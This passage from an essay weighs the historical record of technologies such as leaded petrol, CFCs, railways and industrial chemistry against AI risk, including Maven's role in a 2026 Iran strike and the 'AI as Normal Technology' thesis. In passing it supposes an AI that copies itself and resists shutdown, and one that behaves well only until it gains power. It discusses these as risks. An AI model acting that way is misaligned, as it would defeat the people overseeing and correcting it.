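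Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the warning, and every country later ratified it. Newman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, modelled a world where CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. That world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Young and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, added the damage that ultraviolet light does to plants. They estimated that CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases, would have warmed the world by about 1.7°C by the end of the century, and that the loss of carbon stored in forests and soils would have added another 0.5 to 1°C. Both models assume that nobody would have reacted as the ozone disappeared. People would surely have noticed well before 2065, so these figures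 are better evidence of how dangerous the chemicals were than of what would have happened without the treaty.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that scientists in the 2022 UN assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026. A single year's ozone hole can mislead about the trend in either direction. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since the early 1990s, according to WMO (2026), while NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA attributes its size to unusual winds and estimates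 that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

The remedy has also had problems. The chemicals that eventually replaced CFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026*, this step avoids 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The protocol also exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals. Negotiators had assumed that only 0.5% would leak, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). Together with debris from spacecraft, these leaks could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Farman's discovery depended on the kind of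 routine measurements used to track the recovery, but the network of instruments that makes them is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### The bromine near miss

Crutzen said in his 1995 Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, that the outcome could easily have been far worse. Crutzen and Brauch include a later version of this account. Bromine attacks ozone much as chlorine does, but most of it is already in an active form and doesn't need icy clouds to release it, which makes it almost a hundred times as dangerous per atom. If the chemical industry had based its refrigerants and sprays on bromine instead of chlorine, Crutzen argued, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. He concluded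 that we had been "extremely lucky", because nobody had worried about the atmospheric effects of either element before 1974.

Crutzen's account may overstate how likely manufacturers were to use bromine instead of chlorine in refrigerants. Bromine is much scarcer and more expensive, and its compounds are heavier, so manufacturers had good commercial reasons to prefer chlorine. But those reasons had nothing to do with ozone. Chlorine happened to be both cheaper and less destructive to ozone, and if bromine had been cheaper, no regulator in 1930 would have known to object to its use.

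Industry did use bromine on a smaller scale, in fire extinguishers and in methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill pests. The 1975 paper *The chemistry of atmospheric bromine* estimated that bromine had already reduced the world's ozone by about 0.3% and warned about the growing use of methyl bromide. Governments later restricted methyl bromide, and the science journalist Sid Perkins reports that bromine in the lower atmosphere then fell by about 5% from its 1998 peak. Chemists spotted this danger early, but they were looking because of the alarm over CFCs a year before.

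In the base-rate argument, refrigeration counts as one more technology without a catastrophe. Observation selection can't explain that result, since many people would have survived a worldwide ozone hole and recorded it. But if Crutzen is even partly right, the good outcome depended as much on the price of bromine as on anyone's caution, and we might not be as lucky with the next useful chemical.

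### Climate change

Steam engines, internal combustion engines and most power stations burn coal, oil or gas. The carbon in the fuel becomes carbon dioxide, which lets sunlight in but absorbs some of the heat the Earth gives off. Oceans and plants take up roughly half of each year's emissions, and much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 420.

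Thomas Newcomen's steam engine started pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 5 or 6°C, but he expected this to take a very long time and welcomed the prospect. Scientists advising the American president gave the first official warning in 1965. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992 and set binding emissions limits for rich countries in 1997. Global emissions from fossil fuels nevertheless reached a new record in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project.

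The WMO estimates that global temperature was about 1.55°C above the 1850–1900 average in 2024 and about 1.44°C above it in 2025. UNEP's 2025 *Emissions Gap Report* projects 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century under current policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments keep their latest pledges. These projections are lower than the 3 to 3.5°C projected at the time of the 2015 Paris Agreement, but the world is still getting warmer.

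Estimates of deaths from climate change vary with what researchers count. The Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health, attributed about 546,000 deaths a year to heat between 2012 and 2021, some of which would have happened without warming. The World Health Organization expects about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from heat, malaria, diarrhoea and undernutrition. In *The mortality cost of carbon*, Bressler (2021) projected 83 million extra deaths by 2100, when the rate would reach 4.6 million a year. He assumed about 4°C of warming, well above UNEP's projection. None of these totals includes deaths from war or state collapse.

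Those omissions are central to a dispute about the worst outcomes. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) argued that researchers have neglected warming of 3°C or more and the ways it could lead to mass death. It focused less on heat itself than on chains of events in which failed harvests, disease and conflict make one another worse, with climate change mostly acting as an amplifier. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understudied nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied that the literature already leans heavily on extreme scenarios, some of which assume the world will burn far more coal than is now expected. Kemp and colleagues answered that emissions are only part of the uncertainty, because the climate could be more sensitive to carbon dioxide than central estimates suggest.

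Both points seem partly right. The highest emissions scenarios have become less plausible, which makes the highest temperatures less likely but still possible. But the larger disagreement is over how societies would cope with 3°C, and a better forecast of coal use can't resolve that. Past famines and wars offer some guidance, but no modern society has experienced warming on this scale.

### The bar of 1% in ten years

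To count as a mass-death catastrophe today, a steady harm would have to kill 1% of humanity, or about 83 million people, over ten years, which is about 8.3 million a year. At UNEP's figure, leaded petrol would have killed about 12 million people in a decade. The Lancet Countdown's figure for heat deaths comes to about 5.5 million over the same length of time. Nobody has a reliable worldwide count of deaths from ozone depletion, but the extra skin cancers it caused can't have come close to the threshold. Even at Bressler's rate for 2100, climate change would kill 46 million people in ten years, less than 0.5% of the population expected by then.

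Lead from all sources comes closest to meeting the threshold. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana's central estimate implies 55 million deaths in a decade, or about 0.7% of the world's 2019 population. The top of their range, about 8.3 million deaths a year, would just exceed the threshold. The Global Burden of Disease study's figure implies only 8.5 million deaths in a decade. So whether lead has been causing a mass-death catastrophe that most people haven't noticed depends partly on how it affects the heart, which is still unsettled.

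So slow harm can reach the bar, but it's much less likely to. With today's population, a pollutant that killed 5 million people a year for a century would never qualify, even though it would kill 500 million people, about seven times as many as the Second World War. Lost IQ points and years of poor health don't count at all, because the bar measures only deaths. A forecaster estimating how much damage technology does would need a different measure.

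There is still a good reason to keep the ten-year limit. A harm that kills slowly leaves people time to find and remove the cause, which a sudden harm may not do. But that means the low tolls in these three cases are reassuring only if people use the time.

### How long correction took

| Case | First use | Early warning | First broad limits | Where the remedy stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1924–1925 | 1970s | Sale for cars ended in 2021 |
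| CFCs | 1930s | 1974 | 1987 | Antarctic ozone may recover by about 2066 |
| Fossil fuels | 1712 | 1965 | 1997, for rich countries | Emissions at a record in 2025 |

An optimist can read this table as a history of success. Each time, scientists worked out the cause and governments responded. The two specialised products are almost gone from ordinary use, and climate projections have improved. An optimist would therefore expect people to deal with AI too if it does harm on a similar scale.

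Early warning doesn't guarantee an early remedy. Doctors objected to leaded petrol within two years of its first sale, but governments didn't act for about another fifty years. Chance also played a large part in some of the corrections. Catalytic converters happened to need unleaded petrol, and a small group of scientists had kept measuring ozone at a remote Antarctic station. The table would omit any harms that nobody has yet traced to a technology.

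I think the evidence supports a narrower claim than either reading. Governments moved fastest where a few companies made a product that customers could replace. Countries could remove lead from petrol without giving up cars, and CFCs from refrigerators without giving up refrigeration. Correction has been slowest for fossil fuels, because the harm comes from burning them and large parts of the economy depend on that. This should worry anyone who calls AI a general-purpose technology and takes comfort from the ozone treaty. A dangerous feature of one AI product might be removed as lead was from petrol, but a harm that came from the capabilities that make AI useful everywhere would be slower to correct, as carbon dioxide emissions have been.

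### Harms from AI that could wait

Even the ozone treaty took 13 years from the first warning. Some harms from AI would probably allow that much time. If people lost skills because they relied on chatbots, or if automated decisions disadvantaged some groups of borrowers, the damage would build up slowly and governments could still change the rules. To detect it, researchers would need measurements like the blood tests that revealed the effects of lead, along with records of how people were doing before the technology spread. Such records are hard to reconstruct afterwards, and AI companies hold much of the data on how people use their products.

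Other harms would not leave that much time. If someone used AI to design and release a contagious pathogen, most of the deaths could come within months. An AI system that could copy itself and prevent people from shutting it down, if one ever existed, could also do most of its harm within months. A ban adopted 13 years later would come too late in either case, so any protection would have to be in place beforehand.

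Disempowerment doesn't fit either group well, because it could happen slowly and still be impossible to reverse. While the ozone layer thinned, chemists kept measuring it and governments could still regulate the factories. A society that handed more and more of its decisions to AI systems might have decades to notice the problem, but by the end it could depend on those same systems to detect and fix it.

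## Printing, railways, telegraphs and industrial chemistry in war

Governments had decades to notice the harm from lead and CFCs, but the world wars each killed more than 1% of humanity within six years. That makes the wars the most likely counterexamples to the claim that technology has not caused mass death. Whether they count depends on how much technology made wars more likely, larger or longer. Printing, railways, the telegraph and industrial chemistry are useful tests because people developed all four mainly for peaceful purposes.

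### Printing and religious war

Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450. When Martin Luther attacked the Church's sale of indulgences in 1517, printers in Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel issued his theses within months. Cheap pamphlets may have led to war indirectly, by helping Protestantism spread and so contributing to conflict between Protestants and Catholics.

There is good evidence for the first step, from printing to Protestantism. Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Comparing cities with and without presses would be misleading, because printers preferred large, literate towns that might have turned Protestant anyway. Rubin instead used each city's distance from Mainz. Printing spread outwards from there, so nearby cities tended to get presses earlier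 for reasons that had little to do with their religious views.

This method works only if distance from Mainz affected religion through printing alone, but cities near Mainz also shared trade routes and rulers, which could have affected religion too. A press was not enough by itself to make a city Protestant, since Cologne was a major printing centre and stayed Catholic.

Competition between printers seems to have mattered too. Research on more than 190 cities and towns, summarised by Naked Capitalism in *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), found that cities with more printing firms on the eve of the Reformation later produced more Protestant material, even after allowing for how much they had printed before. A council could put pressure on a single printer, but where there were several, one of them would probably take the business. Dittmar and Seabold, in *New media and competition*,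 also found that Protestant printing was associated with changes in city institutions. They checked their results using the deaths of printers, which altered local competition at times unrelated to religion.

The second step is much less certain. The Hussites of Bohemia fought a religious war in the 1420s, before Europe had printing presses, so a revolt against the Church could happen without them. After 1555 the German states had about sixty years of relative peace, although Protestants and Catholics kept printing attacks on each other. The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 with a Protestant revolt in Bohemia, but Catholic France later paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the Catholic Habsburgs, and then joined the war on Sweden's side. By then rivalry between states mattered at least as much as doctrine.

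Estimates of the Thirty Years' War's death toll usually range from 4.5 to 8 million, mostly from hunger and disease. This was about 0.8 to 1.5% of humanity, but the deaths were spread over thirty years, so the war probably did not kill 1% in any ten-year period. Even if printing were to blame for the whole war, it would be hard to say that it caused a mass-death catastrophe.

Printing played a more direct part in the persecution of witches. Europeans had believed in witchcraft for centuries, but large-scale hunts began only after scholars developed a new theory of it in manuals that told judges how to find and convict witches. The best known, the *Malleus Maleficarum*, was first printed in the 1480s. In *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024) combined the dates and places of such publications with trial records, accounting for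 climate, the strength of governments, religious competition and links between cities. They found that cities were more likely to start holding trials after manuals had been published nearby and after neighbouring cities had held trials.

However, the worst persecution lasted from about 1560 to 1630, beginning more than seventy years after the *Malleus* was published. Printers also published books against the trials. Courts executed perhaps 40,000 to 60,000 people, or about 0.01% of humanity. This example is more useful for showing how a communication technology can spread a harmful practice than for counting catastrophes.

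### Railways and the size of armies

A marching army must carry its food or take it from the country it passes through. If it stays in one place, it soon eats everything nearby, which limits how many men a general can keep together. Napoleon took around half a million men into Russia in 1812 and lost most of them, many to hunger, disease and cold. A railway can bring food, shells and fresh soldiers to the same place every day for years. In 1870 Prussia and its allies moved more than 450,000 men to the French frontier by rail in about eighteen days.

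Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, used data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found that railways significantly increased the size of armies. The main rival explanation is the French Revolution, which introduced mass conscription in 1793 and called on citizens to fight for the nation. If politics had been decisive, armies should have grown to a new level after the Revolution and stayed there, but they found little sign of this.

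They also found that the effect of technology later reversed. In the late twentieth century, missiles and aircraft could deliver explosives accurately from far away, which made huge armies less useful. Technology can therefore also reduce the number of soldiers a war puts at risk.

The railway evidence is hard to interpret because states that built railways were also getting richer, counting their citizens, taxing them more effectively and training reserves. Thirteen countries is a small sample for separating these causes, and the cases weren't independent because rivals copied one another's armies. Still, the First World War is hard to explain without railways, because no other transport of the time could have supplied millions of men on the same front for four years. Railways also made quick victories harder because they tended to help the defender, who could bring up reserves by train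 while the attacker advanced on foot.

### Timetables and telegrams in July 1914

Some historians think that railways also helped to start the war. In *War by Time-Table* (1969), A. J. P. Taylor argued that the great powers became trapped by their own plans for mobilisation, meaning the calling up of reserves and their movement to the frontier. The reasoning goes like this:

1. An army that mobilised late might lose before it was ready, so no government could safely wait once a rival had started.
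2. Railway staffs had planned thousands of trains in advance, and they thought that changing the plan halfway through would cause chaos. Russia's generals, for example, warned the Tsar that mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone would disrupt any later mobilisation against Germany.
3. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready. Its troops had to seize Liège, in neutral Belgium, within days, so Germany could not mobilise and then wait for talks.

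On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser briefly thought Britain might keep France out of the war, and he asked for the whole army to go east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him this was impossible. General Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the army's railway section, took offence and published a book in 1925 explaining how the railways could have moved the army east.

Critics say Taylor's argument understates the politicians' responsibility. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), argued that the leaders generally understood that mobilisation meant war and did not enter it out of ignorance of their own plans. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July although its army would not be ready to attack for about two weeks, so no timetable required the declaration. Russia and Austria-Hungary had also taken military measures against each other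 in the winter of 1912–13 without going to war. Germany's timetable left its leaders little chance to reconsider once mobilisation began, but they had chosen a plan with that constraint and decided to carry it out.

The telegraph may have contributed to war by leaving governments less time to think. In *Under the Wire* (2003), the historian David Paull Nickles argues that it sped up diplomatic crises and put pressure on governments to answer before tempers had cooled. During the Trent affair of 1861, when the US navy seized two Confederate envoys from a British ship, no working cable crossed the Atlantic, so messages took almost two weeks each way and both governments had time to calm down. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum. Over the following days ministers and ambassadors worked through piles of telegrams, often with little sleep, and some messages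 were out of date by the time they arrived.

But slow messages can also cause wars. In June 1812 the United States declared war on Britain two days after the British government announced it would withdraw the trade restrictions that were one of the main American complaints. The news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. And on the evening of 29 July 1914, the Tsar called off general mobilisation after a telegram from the Kaiser, though his ministers persuaded him to order it again the next day.

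Almost four weeks passed between the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and the ultimatum, which is an even better reason for doubt. Austria-Hungary had plenty of time to reflect and used it to prepare for a confrontation. Telegraphs and timetables probably made the last week of July more dangerous, but the evidence that technology made the war bigger is better than the evidence that it caused the war.

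### Nitrogen and poison gas

Industrial chemistry helped Germany keep fighting in the First World War. Explosives require nitric acid, which manufacturers before the war made largely from Chilean nitrate. When Britain's blockade cut off those shipments in 1914, Germany had stocks for only a short war. The chemical company BASF had opened the first Haber–Bosch plant at Oppau in 1913 to make ammonia for fertiliser. In 1915 it began converting ammonia into nitrates for explosives on a large scale, and in 1917 it opened a bigger plant at Leuna.

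Germany had other sources of nitrogen, including gas from coke ovens, an older process that used calcium carbide, and nitrate captured at Antwerp. So historians can't be sure the war would have ended early without Haber–Bosch, though Germany would have found it much harder to continue. Using nitrogen for shells left less for fertiliser, which reduced harvests in a country already short of food.

Erisman et al.'s estimate of 100 to 150 million deaths linked to the explosives is too broad to use as a count. It is about as large as many estimates of all deaths in the century's wars, including those from starvation, disease and death camps. The Allies also made most of their First World War explosives with Chilean nitrate, not synthetic ammonia. A fair figure for Haber–Bosch would include only the deaths that would not have happened without it, and nobody knows that number. It could still be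 in the millions, because if the war had ended in 1916 without Haber–Bosch, many of the soldiers who died in the next two years would have survived.

Poison gas was the most feared chemical weapon, but it killed far fewer soldiers than shells did. Fritz Haber, who had invented the ammonia process, supervised the German release of chlorine at Ypres in April 1915. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, about 1% of the military dead, partly because armies soon issued masks and the wind could blow the gas back. Gas was far deadlier against unprotected prisoners. At Auschwitz, the Nazis murdered most of their roughly 1.1 million victims in gas chambers, using a commercial pesticide.

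### Whether wars have become deadlier

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that wars have killed a shrinking share of humanity over the long run, whereas one might expect a growing share if technology amplifies war. When he adjusted the death tolls of history's worst atrocities for the world's population at the time, the Second World War ranked ninth and the An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China ranked first.

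That ranking depends on very uncertain numbers. Pinker used a toll of 36 million for the rebellion, based on the difference between two Chinese censuses, but much of that difference probably reflects a weakened government that could no longer count its people. Another common estimate is 13 million. Even at that lower figure, the rebellion would have killed a larger share of the world's population than the Second World War did.

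Pinker's critics mainly dispute how much anyone can learn from the decades since 1945. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb found that the death tolls of wars over two thousand years follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few enormous wars account for much of the total. The average death toll of past wars therefore probably understates the true average, because the worst possible wars are so rare that the sample may not include one. They also found that the largest wars are typically about a century or more apart, so seventy years without one is weak evidence of a decline.

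Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion in 2018 from 95 wars between states fought from 1823 to 2003. He found that the long peace after 1945 could have occurred even if the underlying risk of war had not changed, and calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to rule that out. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked separately at how often wars begin and how deadly they become. He found no downward trend in deadliness, even relative to the populations of the countries fighting.

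These findings don't support the view that technology has made war deadlier either. Data too noisy to reveal a decline could also be too noisy to reveal a rise. A flat trend could also result from changes that cancel out. In most wars before the twentieth century, disease killed more soldiers than weapons did. Vaccines, clean water and surgery then saved many soldiers while better artillery killed more of them, so total deaths could stay about the same even as weapons became much more destructive.

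There is a little more evidence that technology has made killing faster. The Thirty Years' War and the Second World War killed similar shares of Europe's population, by Palladium's figures, but the first took thirty years and the second took six. Steinhardt's draft lists four wars that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, and two happened after the first intercity railway opened in 1830. That period makes up about 9% of the 2,250 years his list covers. If the risk had been constant, the chance of two or more of the four wars falling in that period would have been about 4%.

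That calculation is weak evidence by itself. It uses four events and a dividing line chosen after the fact, and earlier records are much worse. It also leaves out slower wars such as the Mongol conquests and the Taiping Rebellion.

### Recounting the 24

None of the 24 general-purpose technologies listed by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar caused extinction, so the Jeffreys prior gives an estimate of 2%. With the same formula, the estimate for mass death depends on how many of the technologies a forecaster blames for a catastrophe. If he blames the First World War on the railway and the Second on the internal combustion engine, which powered the tanks, lorries and aircraft, the estimate is (2 + 0.5)/(24 + 1), or 10%.

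Counting only two entries is difficult to justify. Shell factories ran on steam and electricity, steamships carried troops and food across the oceans, and mass production supplied tanks and aircraft by the thousand. A forecaster could reasonably count all nine industrial entries, from the steam engine to mass production, which raises the estimate to 38%.

| How the forecaster counts | Cases | Charged | Jeffreys estimate |
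|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 24 | 0 | 2% |
| Mass death, with one technology charged for each world war | 24 | 2 | 10% |
| Mass death, with all nine industrial technologies charged | 24 | 9 | 38% |
| Mass death, with the nine merged into a single case | 16 | 1 | 9% |

The 38% is misleading because the formula treats the nine charged technologies as independent cases, although the same two wars produced all nine charges. If diplomats had settled the crisis of July 1914, there would be no charges from the first war, and perhaps none from the second, which grew partly out of the first.

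Merging the nine technologies removes most of this double counting and brings the estimate back to 9%. But it treats the whole industrial age as one case, so the estimate rests on a single failure. Most of the other fifteen cases are technologies like bronze and the water wheel. The 10% figure has a similar problem, because the two world wars were not really independent events.

Counting amplifiers makes the record look several times worse for mass death than for extinction. But none of these figures is the probability that a new technology will add a catastrophe to those that would have happened anyway. Some wars would have been terrible even without the railway or the engine, as the An Lushan Rebellion was. The figures also don't cover a set period, so 10% doesn't mean a 10% risk in the next decade.

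### AI in the Iran war

Like these earlier technologies, AI is already used in war. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to officials, the system identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

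On the first day, missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, puts the toll at at least 157, most of them children. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November, so accounts of what went wrong depend largely on what officials told reporters.

They broadly agree that the underlying mistake was in the main American targeting database, which still listed the school as a military site. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, but satellite images had shown separating walls and a playground for years. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that at least some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had recorded them in the database.

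The dispute is over how much the AI contributed. Maven reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes, according to Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Some staff reportedly expected the software to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not for Minab. The officials also blamed cuts to the teams that protect civilians. The team for the region had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-protection specialist reviewed the site.

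Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, puts the blame on people, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof makes a similar case in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), pointing to American strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021 that killed civilians by mistake.

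Those earlier strikes show that armies make such mistakes without Maven, but Maven could still have made a difference. Even if it never made an individual decision worse, it could increase the number of mistakes by increasing the number of strikes. If one target in a thousand were wrong, a list of 13,000 would contain about 13 wrong ones. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up the errors already in them.

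Better software might instead lower the error rate enough to save lives overall. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that the military's Maven software had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But a rise in deaths after the military adopted Maven doesn't show that the software caused the increase, because orders or the intensity of the fighting may also have changed.

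The deaths at Minab are far below the level of a mass-death catastrophe, and the strikes still had human approval. The incident is relevant because AI seems to have sped up a decision, as the telegraph did, and because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI is a normal technology leaves military AI aside. Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The feature will help only if commanders give staff time to act on its warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform already contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officers had ignored them for "expediency".

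## The case that AI is a normal technology

Someone can expect AI to follow the path of electricity without counting how many past technologies ended in catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor do this in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI does good or harm mostly when people put it to use, not when researchers develop it.
2. Useful products take longer to build than better models do, and people and organisations take longer still to change how they work. With earlier general-purpose technologies this took decades.
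3. Slow change gives companies and regulators time to notice problems and fix them.
4. Meanwhile, people can keep control of AI systems by limiting what the systems have the power to do.

"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that governments should make society better at absorbing shocks, which it calls resilience, and should avoid drastic steps such as confining powerful AI to a few licensed companies. It presents its view of AI's future as a median expectation, without attaching probabilities, and a median forecast can be correct even if there is a 5% chance of catastrophe.

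### Why new technology spreads slowly

Narayanan's slides for the World Bank illustrate the stages with software. A language model is a new capability, and an AI code editor is a product built on it. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, people change how they do things, for example by expecting software tailored to each user. Each stage has its own delays, so a much better model doesn't automatically speed up the later ones.

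"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electric factory as its main historical example. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the gains in productivity took about forty years to appear, as the economic historian Paul David showed in 1990. Factory owners who only swapped steam for electricity saved little. To benefit, they had to rearrange their machines, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to work out these changes by experiment.

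Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly "predicting" cases that doctors had already spotted. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious about adopting AI.

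Learning through practice in the real world is also slow. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put thousands of cars on the road while they still drove badly.

Adoption figures can also exaggerate how much people use a technology. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

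### Control, accidents and races

Narayanan and Kapoor think "superintelligence" is a misleading idea because people's power over the world comes more from their tools than from their brains. They prefer to describe the feared loss of control as two steps, in which AI systems gain power as they become more capable and people then lose control of them. Researchers who work on *alignment*, or making AI act as its developers and users intend, focus on the second step. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on the first, by keeping capable systems from gaining much power.

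Engineers already have many ways to keep AI systems under control. They can give a system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and have it stop automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Auditors can test the system before release, and monitors can call in a person when it behaves oddly. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because reviewers would soon approve decisions without checking them, or the company would lose to a less careful competitor. They still expect companies to want control, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying.

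Narayanan and Kapoor treat races between companies as an old problem with known remedies. American meatpackers and steamboat operators once cut corners on safety because the harm fell on other people, until regulation made the companies bear the consequences. Among developers of driverless cars, the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber, whose safety records were worse. Social media is their counterexample. Companies raced to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to show that a feed caused a particular harm. Ordinary regulation works less well when people can't see what hurt them, as they couldn't with leaded petrol.

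"AI as Normal Technology" argues that accidents needn't lead to a race between countries, since governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. This is a fair point about civilian accidents, but the paper excludes military AI, and military use did the most to worsen the record of earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor do expect AI to cause other serious harms, including job losses in some occupations, more inequality, mass surveillance and help for authoritarian governments. They think AI would amplify problems that societies already have. They consider these harms unlikely to be existential but, if AI is a normal technology, more important than the catastrophic risks.

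### "Speculative" risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intent, by far the most speculative of the risks they cover. They call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more observations then resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation wouldn't remove most of the uncertainty.

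Calling a risk speculative in this sense doesn't make it small. A 2% chance of an asteroid strike was worth measuring carefully, and nobody was justified in treating it as zero before the measurements came in. The definition supports more research on misalignment, but showing that the risk is low requires a separate argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This testing should catch systems that misunderstand instructions, but not one that behaves well only until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to look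 for signs of it. The research would still have to establish whether these methods will be enough.

### Mechanisms and frequencies

Narayanan and Kapoor liken AI to electricity, but they also hold that AI risk has no useful reference class, so they derive no base rate from the comparison. This looks inconsistent, because if AI is too unusual for the probability of disaster to be estimated from past technologies, their history may not be grounds for reassurance either.

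The best way to reconcile the two claims is to read the comparison as one about mechanisms, not frequencies. An engineer with no accident statistics for a new type of bridge can't state its failure rate, but can still expect its steel to bear loads as steel does elsewhere. Similarly, because people and firms haven't changed much, someone can expect firms to take years to reorganise around AI without claiming to know how often new technologies kill everyone. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* allows for this reasoning, since it accepts that past breakthroughs and disasters can give qualitative insights and rejects only the numerical estimates.

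Narayanan and Kapoor's argument keeps some of the logic of the base-rate argument. They assume that established patterns of diffusion will apply to AI "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary", which puts the burden of proof in the same place as premise 3 does. But their inference is stronger, because historians have observed diffusion many times, at different speeds and in different countries, whereas nobody has observed a technology causing extinction.

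Relying on slow reorganisation also narrows the argument, because it delays only harms that require thousands of firms to hand work over to AI. It would not delay a terrorist with a laptop. In a May 2026 reply to Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case on misuse depends instead on AI helping defenders more than attackers, and on governments investing in resilience, which they say governments have been reluctant to do.

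*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) separates the economic half of the case from the safety half. The economic half depends on barriers to diffusion, and the safety half depends mainly on the claim that people can control AI without first solving alignment. A reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. So the forty years that factories took to benefit from electricity are evidence about wages and growth, but only indirect evidence about catastrophe.

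### The AI Futures Project's reply

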